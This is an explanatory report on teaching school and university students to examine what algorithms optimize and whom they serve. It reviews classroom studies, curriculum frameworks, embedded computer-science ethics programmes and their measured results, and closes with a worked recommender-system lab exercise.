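Moss studied lessons during the school day, with younger students. Between November 2022 and January 2023, one teacher in southern California gave nine 45-minute lessons to two classes, with a total of 36 students aged 8 to 10. Moss and the teacher planned the lessons together and borrowed several from Payne.

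The sandwich exercise worked. When the teacher asked whether the recipe would change if a doctor made the sandwich, one girl said a doctor would want lettuce and Brussels sprouts in it. The teacher showed pictures of different sandwiches only to the second class, before they started writing, and thought their recipes had more depth and creativity than the first class's. But she had already taught the exercise once by then, so the pictures may not be the reason.

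The YouTube exercise worked less well. Students were supposed to compare the advertisements shown before football highlights with those shown before cleaning tips, but the 2022 World Cup was on, and most of them watched the football and skipped the advertisements. Screenshots would probably have worked better.

In another lesson, students looked at why a Google drawing game had once failed to recognize a high-heeled shoe. "It only had flat shoes in the data," one explained. This was a good answer, and much of the course dealt with biased data. More drawings of high heels would improve the game, but more data can't fix a system whose objective differs from what its users want.

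Moss's study can't show how much students learned. It had no formal test and no comparison class, and Moss helped to write the lessons he was evaluating. He also chose the school because its teaching already favoured inquiry. Of the 36 families, 16 earned more than $200,000 a year. The study does show that some children of this age can discuss whom an algorithm is for.

Newer studies involve more students but don't fill this gap. *A Human-Centered Approach to Ethical AI Education in Underresourced Secondary Schools* (2026) describes a course with recorded lectures, weekly online sessions, debates and role-plays about governance. Nearly 180 high school students completed it, a completion rate of 97.8%. But the course carried college credit, which gave students a reason to finish even if they learned little.

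In *Agents of ViTAL* (2026), students play a game in which they decide together whether a fictional school should adopt an AI tool that gives feedback in class. They hear from different stakeholders, weigh privacy, bias and environmental impact, and have to agree on a ranking. A chatbot joins the discussion as a thinking partner. Trials in four ninth-grade classes found strong engagement and substantive reasoning, though the game is meant for younger students, in middle school. Students who think carefully when a game prompts them may still forget to ask who benefits when they next open an app.

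A better trial would give students a system not covered in the lessons, such as a school bus timetable, and ask them what it optimizes, who might object and how they could check. Comparing their answers with those of a class still waiting for the lessons would show whether the lessons helped.

### A place in the curriculum

In June 2026 the European Commission and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, launched *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI*, a framework for teaching about AI in primary and secondary schools. Parts of it address what a system is optimizing. In one activity, advanced learners look at screenshots of chatbots and apps and discuss whether streak counts, character names and overly agreeable answers might be there to increase engagement. Another advanced competence covers how companies and institutions may build AI systems "to serve particular interests".

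The framework lists that second competence under bias, so a teacher who follows the headings could spend the time on skewed data and never discuss a system that works exactly as its operator intended. The sandwich lesson also suggests that students needn't wait for the advanced level.

PISA, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds, will cover media and AI literacy in 2029 (Teacher magazine, *PISA 2029*). The first draft of the *PISA 2029 Media and Artificial Intelligence Literacy (MAIL) Assessment Framework* (Vargas-Madriz, Piacentini and colleagues, 2026) includes the ideas that economic and political interests shape how companies develop AI, and that design choices build values into its outputs. In the draft's example task, students analyse a news page and search for others in a simulated browser, which is closer to fact-checking than to asking what the search engine maximizes.

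The PISA test could provide the large-scale data this field lacks, but it could also lead governments to demand lessons before anyone knows which ones work. A PISA score is itself a proxy, so schools under pressure to raise it may drill students on simulated browsers.

### Do students just learn that companies are bad?

Some of the teaching material could lead students to answer "money" for every system. Payne wants students to distinguish YouTube's advertised goal, entertaining people, from its "true" goal, making a profit. Teachers are to look for answers showing that Google's search results benefit Google first. "Money" would be partly right about YouTube, but it wouldn't explain why a hospital that wanted to help its sickest patients used a program that overlooked many of them.

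None of these studies measured whether students became more cynical. Moss's students had almost the opposite difficulty when they watched two advertisements for toy insects, one from 1997 in which boys scared girls and a newer one in which boys and girls scared adults. They described the differences well, but nobody could explain why the company had made the change. The course did not explore how companies make money from attention, so we don't know what students would have made of that.

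Having students red-team their own goals is probably the best protection against easy cynicism, because it shows them that good intentions aren't enough. Giving the company a row in the matrix also helps, as does discussing cases where a company's interests overlap with its users', such as a streaming service that loses subscribers when they get bored. A good question for this discussion, from Payne's closing seminar on proposed changes to YouTube's children's app, is whether it is okay if YouTube loses profit.

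### Finding the time

The evidence is clearest on the shortage of class time. Payne's full course takes about 13 hours, while Moss's students had less than seven. Moss and the teacher replaced the ethical matrix with a few questions about what a parent or a doctor would want, and dropped most of the planned coding. When a lesson used tablets, most students needed at least ten of the 45 minutes to get started.

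Preparation takes time too. The teacher had more than ten years' experience but little background in computer science, and worried that she knew the subject only "on the surface". She had weekly planning sessions with Moss, a specialist in educational technology, and few schools could provide that support.

One way is to put the question into existing subjects. *Engaging Teachers to Co-Design Integrated AI Curriculum for K-12 Classrooms* (2020) reports that every group of teachers at a two-session workshop drafted an AI lesson within a core subject. This suggests that teachers can find places for the material, though a draft is easier to produce than a good lesson. A mathematics class, for example, could study the weights in a ranking formula. Rowe (2026) introduces the new European framework in an article of the same name and reports that people consulted about it wanted flexible classroom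 resources, not another subject.

A teacher with only two periods could use the sandwich exercise in the first and the matrix exercise in the second. Both need only paper, and together they cover the choice of a goal and the people it affects.

### Does knowing change what students do?

Nobody knows whether such lessons change how students use their own phones, because these evaluations did not track phone use afterwards. There is reason to expect little change, since few people of any age use the controls that platforms offer, and a student who understands why the next clip is tempting may still watch it.

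MediaSmarts tries to connect knowledge with action by having students find privacy settings, refresh an app's recommendations and train it to show them different things. *Agency-Centered Framework for AI Literacy* (Tench, 2026) adds that people need to understand their own values and goals as well as companies' business models. A student who knows what a feed maximizes can't judge whether it serves her until she has thought about what she wants from it.

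Researchers could track the gap between how long students want to spend on an app and how long they do spend, and see whether it shrinks more in classes that have had the lessons. Screen time alone would be a poor measure of success, since some students may be happy to spend half an hour watching football clips.

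## How can the question be taught in computer science courses?

Some computer science students will one day choose what a system maximizes, so their teachers can go further than the sandwich recipe. Bellenguez and colleagues describe a case study, tested with students since 2020, in which a class designs a navigation app. The case study starts from an algorithm the students already know.

### Designing a navigation app

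At INSA Lyon, an engineering school, students first discover that Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm can fail when travel times change during a trip. Their teachers then ask them to fix the problem. The students build a new graph in which each point combines a junction with an arrival time. Reaching junction *v* at time 1 and reaching it at time 2 become separate points, so the algorithm keeps both and can find the better trip.

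The new graph can be enormous. Suppose a driver chooses between two roads at each of 20 junctions in a row. The second road takes 1 minute longer than the first at the first junction, 2 minutes longer at the next, then 4, and so on. The number of possible arrival times doubles at every junction and passes a million by the end. Students can use this example to answer a trick question from the case study, which is whether they have proved that P = NP by solving an NP-hard problem with Dijkstra's fast algorithm. They haven't, because the algorithm is fast only relative to the size of the new graph. The students finish by proving that the original graph is enough if no car ever overtakes an earlier one.

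The students now have a method that minimizes one driver's travel time, and they list the people it affects. Many list only the driver, because software engineering courses teach students to describe what a program's users need. The teacher asks them to add others, such as the operator, the businesses that advertise in the app, public authorities and residents. Bellenguez and colleagues also count the Earth among those affected.

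The students also list features and the harm each could do. Showing the arrival time, for example, may tempt drivers to speed up to beat it. Warnings about speed cameras, however, may get drivers to slow down.

This resembles the ethical matrix that schoolchildren fill in, except that these students can trace a conflict to its technical cause. The app sends cars past a school because it compares roads only by travel time. The conflict is also about who decides how streets are used. A town council has authority over the streets because it is elected, but an app can change how people use a street without any public debate because it is good at saving drivers time.

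Next, the class asks what data the app needs. Bellenguez and colleagues quote a passage of Waze's privacy policy under which the company periodically collects all the phone numbers in a user's contacts. The numbers help people find friends on the app, but they don't help it find a route. Even the driver's location can stay on the phone, which works out its position from satellite signals without sending anything back. For traffic, the app could use sensors that cities install in the road. Cities tend to provide this data for the roads they want people to use, so an app that relied on it would have less data on side streets, which residents of those streets might welcome.

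Finally, the students weigh remedies. An app could guide drivers between major landmarks and use live traffic only for the last few kilometres, though it would help less when an accident blocks the motorway. A city can build its own app, as Lyon has, but people passing through rarely install it. Even a remedy that works may backfire, because drivers who no longer fear traffic jams may make trips they used to avoid.

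### A three-hour session

In Grenoble, the case study takes up one three-hour session of an optional course in operations research, the mathematics of planning and decisions. The teacher opens by asking what students would miss most if they had to swap their smartphone for one that only made calls and sent texts. Navigation is always among the top three answers. The students then play the role of analysts who have accepted a client's order for a navigation app.

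Bellenguez and colleagues leave the timetable to the teacher. The three hours could go like this:

| Minutes | What the class does |
|---|---|
| 10 | Answers the smartphone question and receives the client's order |
| 10 | Hears a short introduction to ethics |
| 35 | Lists stakeholders, features and possible harms, first alone and then in groups |
| 50 | Finds out why Dijkstra's algorithm fails in changing traffic, and repairs it |
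| 10 | Takes a break |
| 25 | Picks one conflict of interest and traces it to a design choice |
| 20 | Decides which data the app needs and where else they could come from |
| 20 | Proposes remedies and says who could carry out each one |

In Lyon, the teachers start with the algorithm and find that a technical puzzle interests these students. The Grenoble students say they like the combination, but they often leave frustrated that they couldn't say "everything". These are teachers' impressions, and nobody has measured what the students learned.

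### What the teacher should avoid

Bellenguez and colleagues warn teachers not to replace one set of questionable values with another and call it better. If a class decides that the app should minimize traffic on small streets instead of travel time, more cars may queue on a main road, where people also live. The teacher should ask the same questions about the class's proposal as about the original objective.

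They also want students to see the limits of their own responsibility, so that they don't feel overwhelmed. A programmer can change how the app calculates the cost of a road, but can't build a bypass or decide how many people own cars. Drivers, companies and public authorities share the responsibility. Programmers can still explain to the public what the software does and which choices went into it. In the session above, asking who could carry out each remedy helps students see which ones they could work on in their jobs and which they could only argue for as citizens.

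### Inside the technical course, or separate?

Many universities teach ethics in a separate course. Bellenguez and colleagues find that these courses are usually disconnected from the technical ones. They report that students get more involved when a session covers both ethics and technical material, because they can see the link with their future jobs. Students who understand an algorithm are also well placed to judge the trade-offs of changing it.

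Harvard came to a similar view after teaching two separate electives, one on privacy and one on the design of intelligent systems. *Embedded EthiCS* (Grosz, Grant and colleagues, 2018) reports that even students who cared about ethics quickly lost sight of it once they had a technical problem to solve. Harvard therefore began adding short ethics lessons to ordinary computing courses, to make ethical thinking a habit.

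But the same electives show what a separate course can do. Each had room for 24 to 36 students and drew 140 to 150 applicants. Students in the intelligent systems course had time to study several ethical theories and complete a long project. One student analysed news recommender systems and proposed alternative designs. A single lesson is too short for this work. A separate course also has a teacher who knows the subject, whereas an algorithms lecturer may not feel qualified to lead a discussion of justice.

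A university can teach ethics both in a separate course and within core courses, as Stanford does. According to Stanford Engineering, the university has added embedded lessons and other newer efforts to its long-running course on computer ethics. Many universities do neither. *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (Dougherty, 2026) cites a review of 250 computing programmes in which 33% required a separate ethics course. In another study, of 100 American programmes, 55% required some ethics teaching, whether separate or embedded.

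Lecturers often object that they have no time for this question. Dougherty suggests pausing for 10 to 15 minutes after a major theorem so that students can discuss what it means for a real system. He also proposes adding a short written comment to exercises on *reductions*, which turn one problem into another that people know how to solve. In the comment, the student has to name something the reduction leaves out, which is a good way to ask whether an objective matches its purpose. For example, a company that uses software to rank job applicants has, in effect, reduced hiring to predicting a label. Dougherty argues for these ideas but has not tested them.

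The objection he takes most seriously is that such discussions will make a course political. His answer is to ask questions without supplying the conclusions, and to grade students on their reasoning. Grosz and colleagues found that students take the ethics lesson seriously when the assignment counts towards their mark and the professor attends, but Dougherty cites research showing that students who see no value in the lesson will write whatever earns the marks.

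### What the embedded programmes achieved

Harvard's pilot covered 14 courses between spring 2017 and spring 2018. A philosopher, usually a doctoral student, planned one or two class sessions with the professor and set an assignment. According to The Harvard Crimson, this usually meant a single lecture in a semester-long course. Stanford's programme began in 2020 and reaches thousands of undergraduates a year, according to the McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society's *Embedded Ethics*. Toronto and Northeastern University in Boston run similar programmes and have measured more.

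| University | What students received | How it was measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard | One or two sessions and an assignment | Survey afterwards in nine courses | 60 to 100% of respondents in each course said the session helped them think more clearly |
| Stanford | Lectures, homework and assessments in core courses | The programme's description gives no measurements | None given |
| Toronto | Two lessons in an early programming course | Surveys before and after, with a comparison group | Up 4.3 points out of 42, against 0.3 in the comparison group |
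| Northeastern | One or two sessions of 100 minutes | Surveys before and after, without a comparison group | Up 0.34 on a five-point scale for the attitude that rose most |

The strongest evidence comes from Toronto. Somerset's *Notes on : ‘Embedding Ethics in Computer Science Courses’* summarizes a study there that compared 217 students who had ethics lessons with 624 who took a different course. In the lessons, students argued for the interests of an assigned stakeholder in a COVID-19 contact-tracing app. A six-question survey measured students' interest in ethics and their confidence in dealing with it, and those who had the lessons gained about two thirds of a point more per question than the others. But the study did not assign students to the groups at random, and a student can feel more confident without reasoning any better.

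A later Toronto study found that several lessons in one semester raised scores no more than a single lesson did. Scores fell between semesters, and another lesson brought them back up. The University of Toronto's *Publications and Presentations* concludes that a modest number of lessons, spread over a degree, may be enough. A third study, from 2024, suggests that the lessons helped some students handle ethical problems in work placements, again by their own account.

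*The Effectiveness of Embedded Values Analysis Modules in Computer Science Education* (Kopec, Magnani and colleagues, 2022) analysed paired surveys from 189 students at Northeastern. As a check, one question asked how sure students had been, before they enrolled, that they wanted to study computing. The teaching could not have changed this, but the average answer still rose by 0.08. Agreement that designers should consider the moral implications of each choice rose by the same amount, so that gain may mean nothing. The larger changes are better evidence that the teaching had an effect. Students agreed more that value judgements run through the whole design process, and less that any legal design is morally acceptable.

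None of this shows that graduates build better systems. In *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis*, Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues (2026) surveyed 129 computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States about their job searches. All of them attended universities that taught some ethics. On average, respondents ranked pay first among six considerations and ethical concerns last. Among those who had applied to a company linked to something that worried them, only 55% said learning about the link made them less likely to apply.

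The survey was small and had no comparison group without ethics teaching, so it can't show that the teaching failed. Many respondents were also desperate for work, which a lesson on stakeholders can't change. The result supports Bellenguez and colleagues' warning about the limits of individual responsibility.

Ethics courses might encourage too much faith in technology. In a survey reported in *Validation of the Critical Reflection and Agency in Computing Index* (2025), people with ethics training felt more able to make a difference, but were also slightly more inclined towards *techno-solutionism*, the belief that technology can fix social problems. The survey can't show whether the training or the belief came first. Still, a class that ends each discussion with a better app may encourage this belief, so the remedies discussed should include some that need no software, such as a better bus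 service.

### Learning the technique through the harm

Lecturers would have a good reason to refuse ethics lessons that took time away from technical learning. In *The Future of AI Can Be Kind*, a doctoral dissertation at the University of Washington, Register (2024) tested whether one lesson could teach both.

In the first study, university students learned linear regression, which fits a line to data, using a method that reduces the line's errors step by step. Some of them worked with data about themselves. All the students then had to argue against a faulty algorithm for awarding financial aid. Those who had used their own data made more coherent arguments with more technical detail. Register concludes that personal data may improve technical understanding. Because the study compared kinds of data, it is better evidence for the value of a familiar example than for the value of discussing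 harm.

The second study taught *collaborative filtering*, which predicts what one person will like from the behaviour of similar people. Social media users, many of them data science students, explored their own Facebook advertising data in a web app. They learned how the recommendations worked and identified problems, such as the promotion of eating disorders and what happens when people follow a topic because they hate it. Those who understood the technique better were more likely to use it to explain a harm and propose a solution. This result is encouraging, but people who are good at one task may simply be good at the other.

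In a third, preliminary study, students rated 30 cases of algorithmic harm. They found errors more urgent when they could relate to them, so a course built only on students' own experience could leave out people unlike them. They also judged severity mainly by whether someone might die. Teaching may contribute to this habit, since *Ethics Training Agents* (2026) notes that many ethics lessons rely on rare disasters. Most of these students will work on products such as shops and feeds, where the harm is harder to see, as when a recommender wastes half an hour of someone's evening.

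### A lab exercise with two targets

In this exercise, students build one small recommender and give it two different targets. Each student watches some short videos under a nickname. The program records how many minutes they watch, and the next day they rate each video from one to five stars.

To predict what a new viewer, Dev, will do, the program finds the three earlier viewers most like him and averages their results with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If they watched the bicycle lesson for 4, 5 and 3 minutes, the prediction for Dev is

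0.5 × 4 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.2 × 3 = 4.1 minutes

Students run the program once to predict minutes and once to predict stars, keeping the same three viewers and the same weights. Suppose they get these results:

| Video | Made by | Predicted minutes | Predicted stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity quarrels | Media company | 9.2 | 2.1 |
| Pranks | Media company | 8.1 | 2.6 |
| Football highlights | Broadcaster | 7.0 | 4.2 |
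| Cooking lesson | Small creator | 5.2 | 4.4 |
| Bicycle lesson | Small creator | 4.1 | 4.7 |
| Local history | Small creator | 3.0 | 3.9 |

They then compare the top three videos under each target.

| | Ranked by minutes | Ranked by stars |
|---|---|---|
| Top three | Quarrels, pranks, football | Bicycle lesson, cooking, football |
| Predicted viewing, if Dev watches all three | 24.3 minutes | 16.3 minutes |
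| Average predicted rating | 3.0 stars | 4.4 stars |
| Places for small creators | 0 | 2 |

Each student writes down who gains under each target and how they know. An operator that sells advertising would lose a third of Dev's viewing by switching the target from minutes to stars, at least today. Dev would probably be happier with what he saw, and two small creators would gain viewers. The broadcaster does well under both targets. The local historian never makes the top three, so a class that argues only about minutes and stars could easily forget her.

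Students should also hide some of the records from the program and check its predictions against them. They may find that it predicts minutes more accurately than stars. That would be a reason to collect more ratings, but it wouldn't make minutes the better target.

In the last part, students rank the videos by predicted minutes + *w* × predicted stars and look for the values of *w* at which the top three change. At *w* = 1.6, the top three are the same as when the program ranks by minutes alone. The cooking lesson replaces the pranks at about 1.61, and the bicycle lesson replaces the quarrels at about 1.96. Each group picks a value of *w* and defends it to classmates who play Dev, the advertiser and the local historian.
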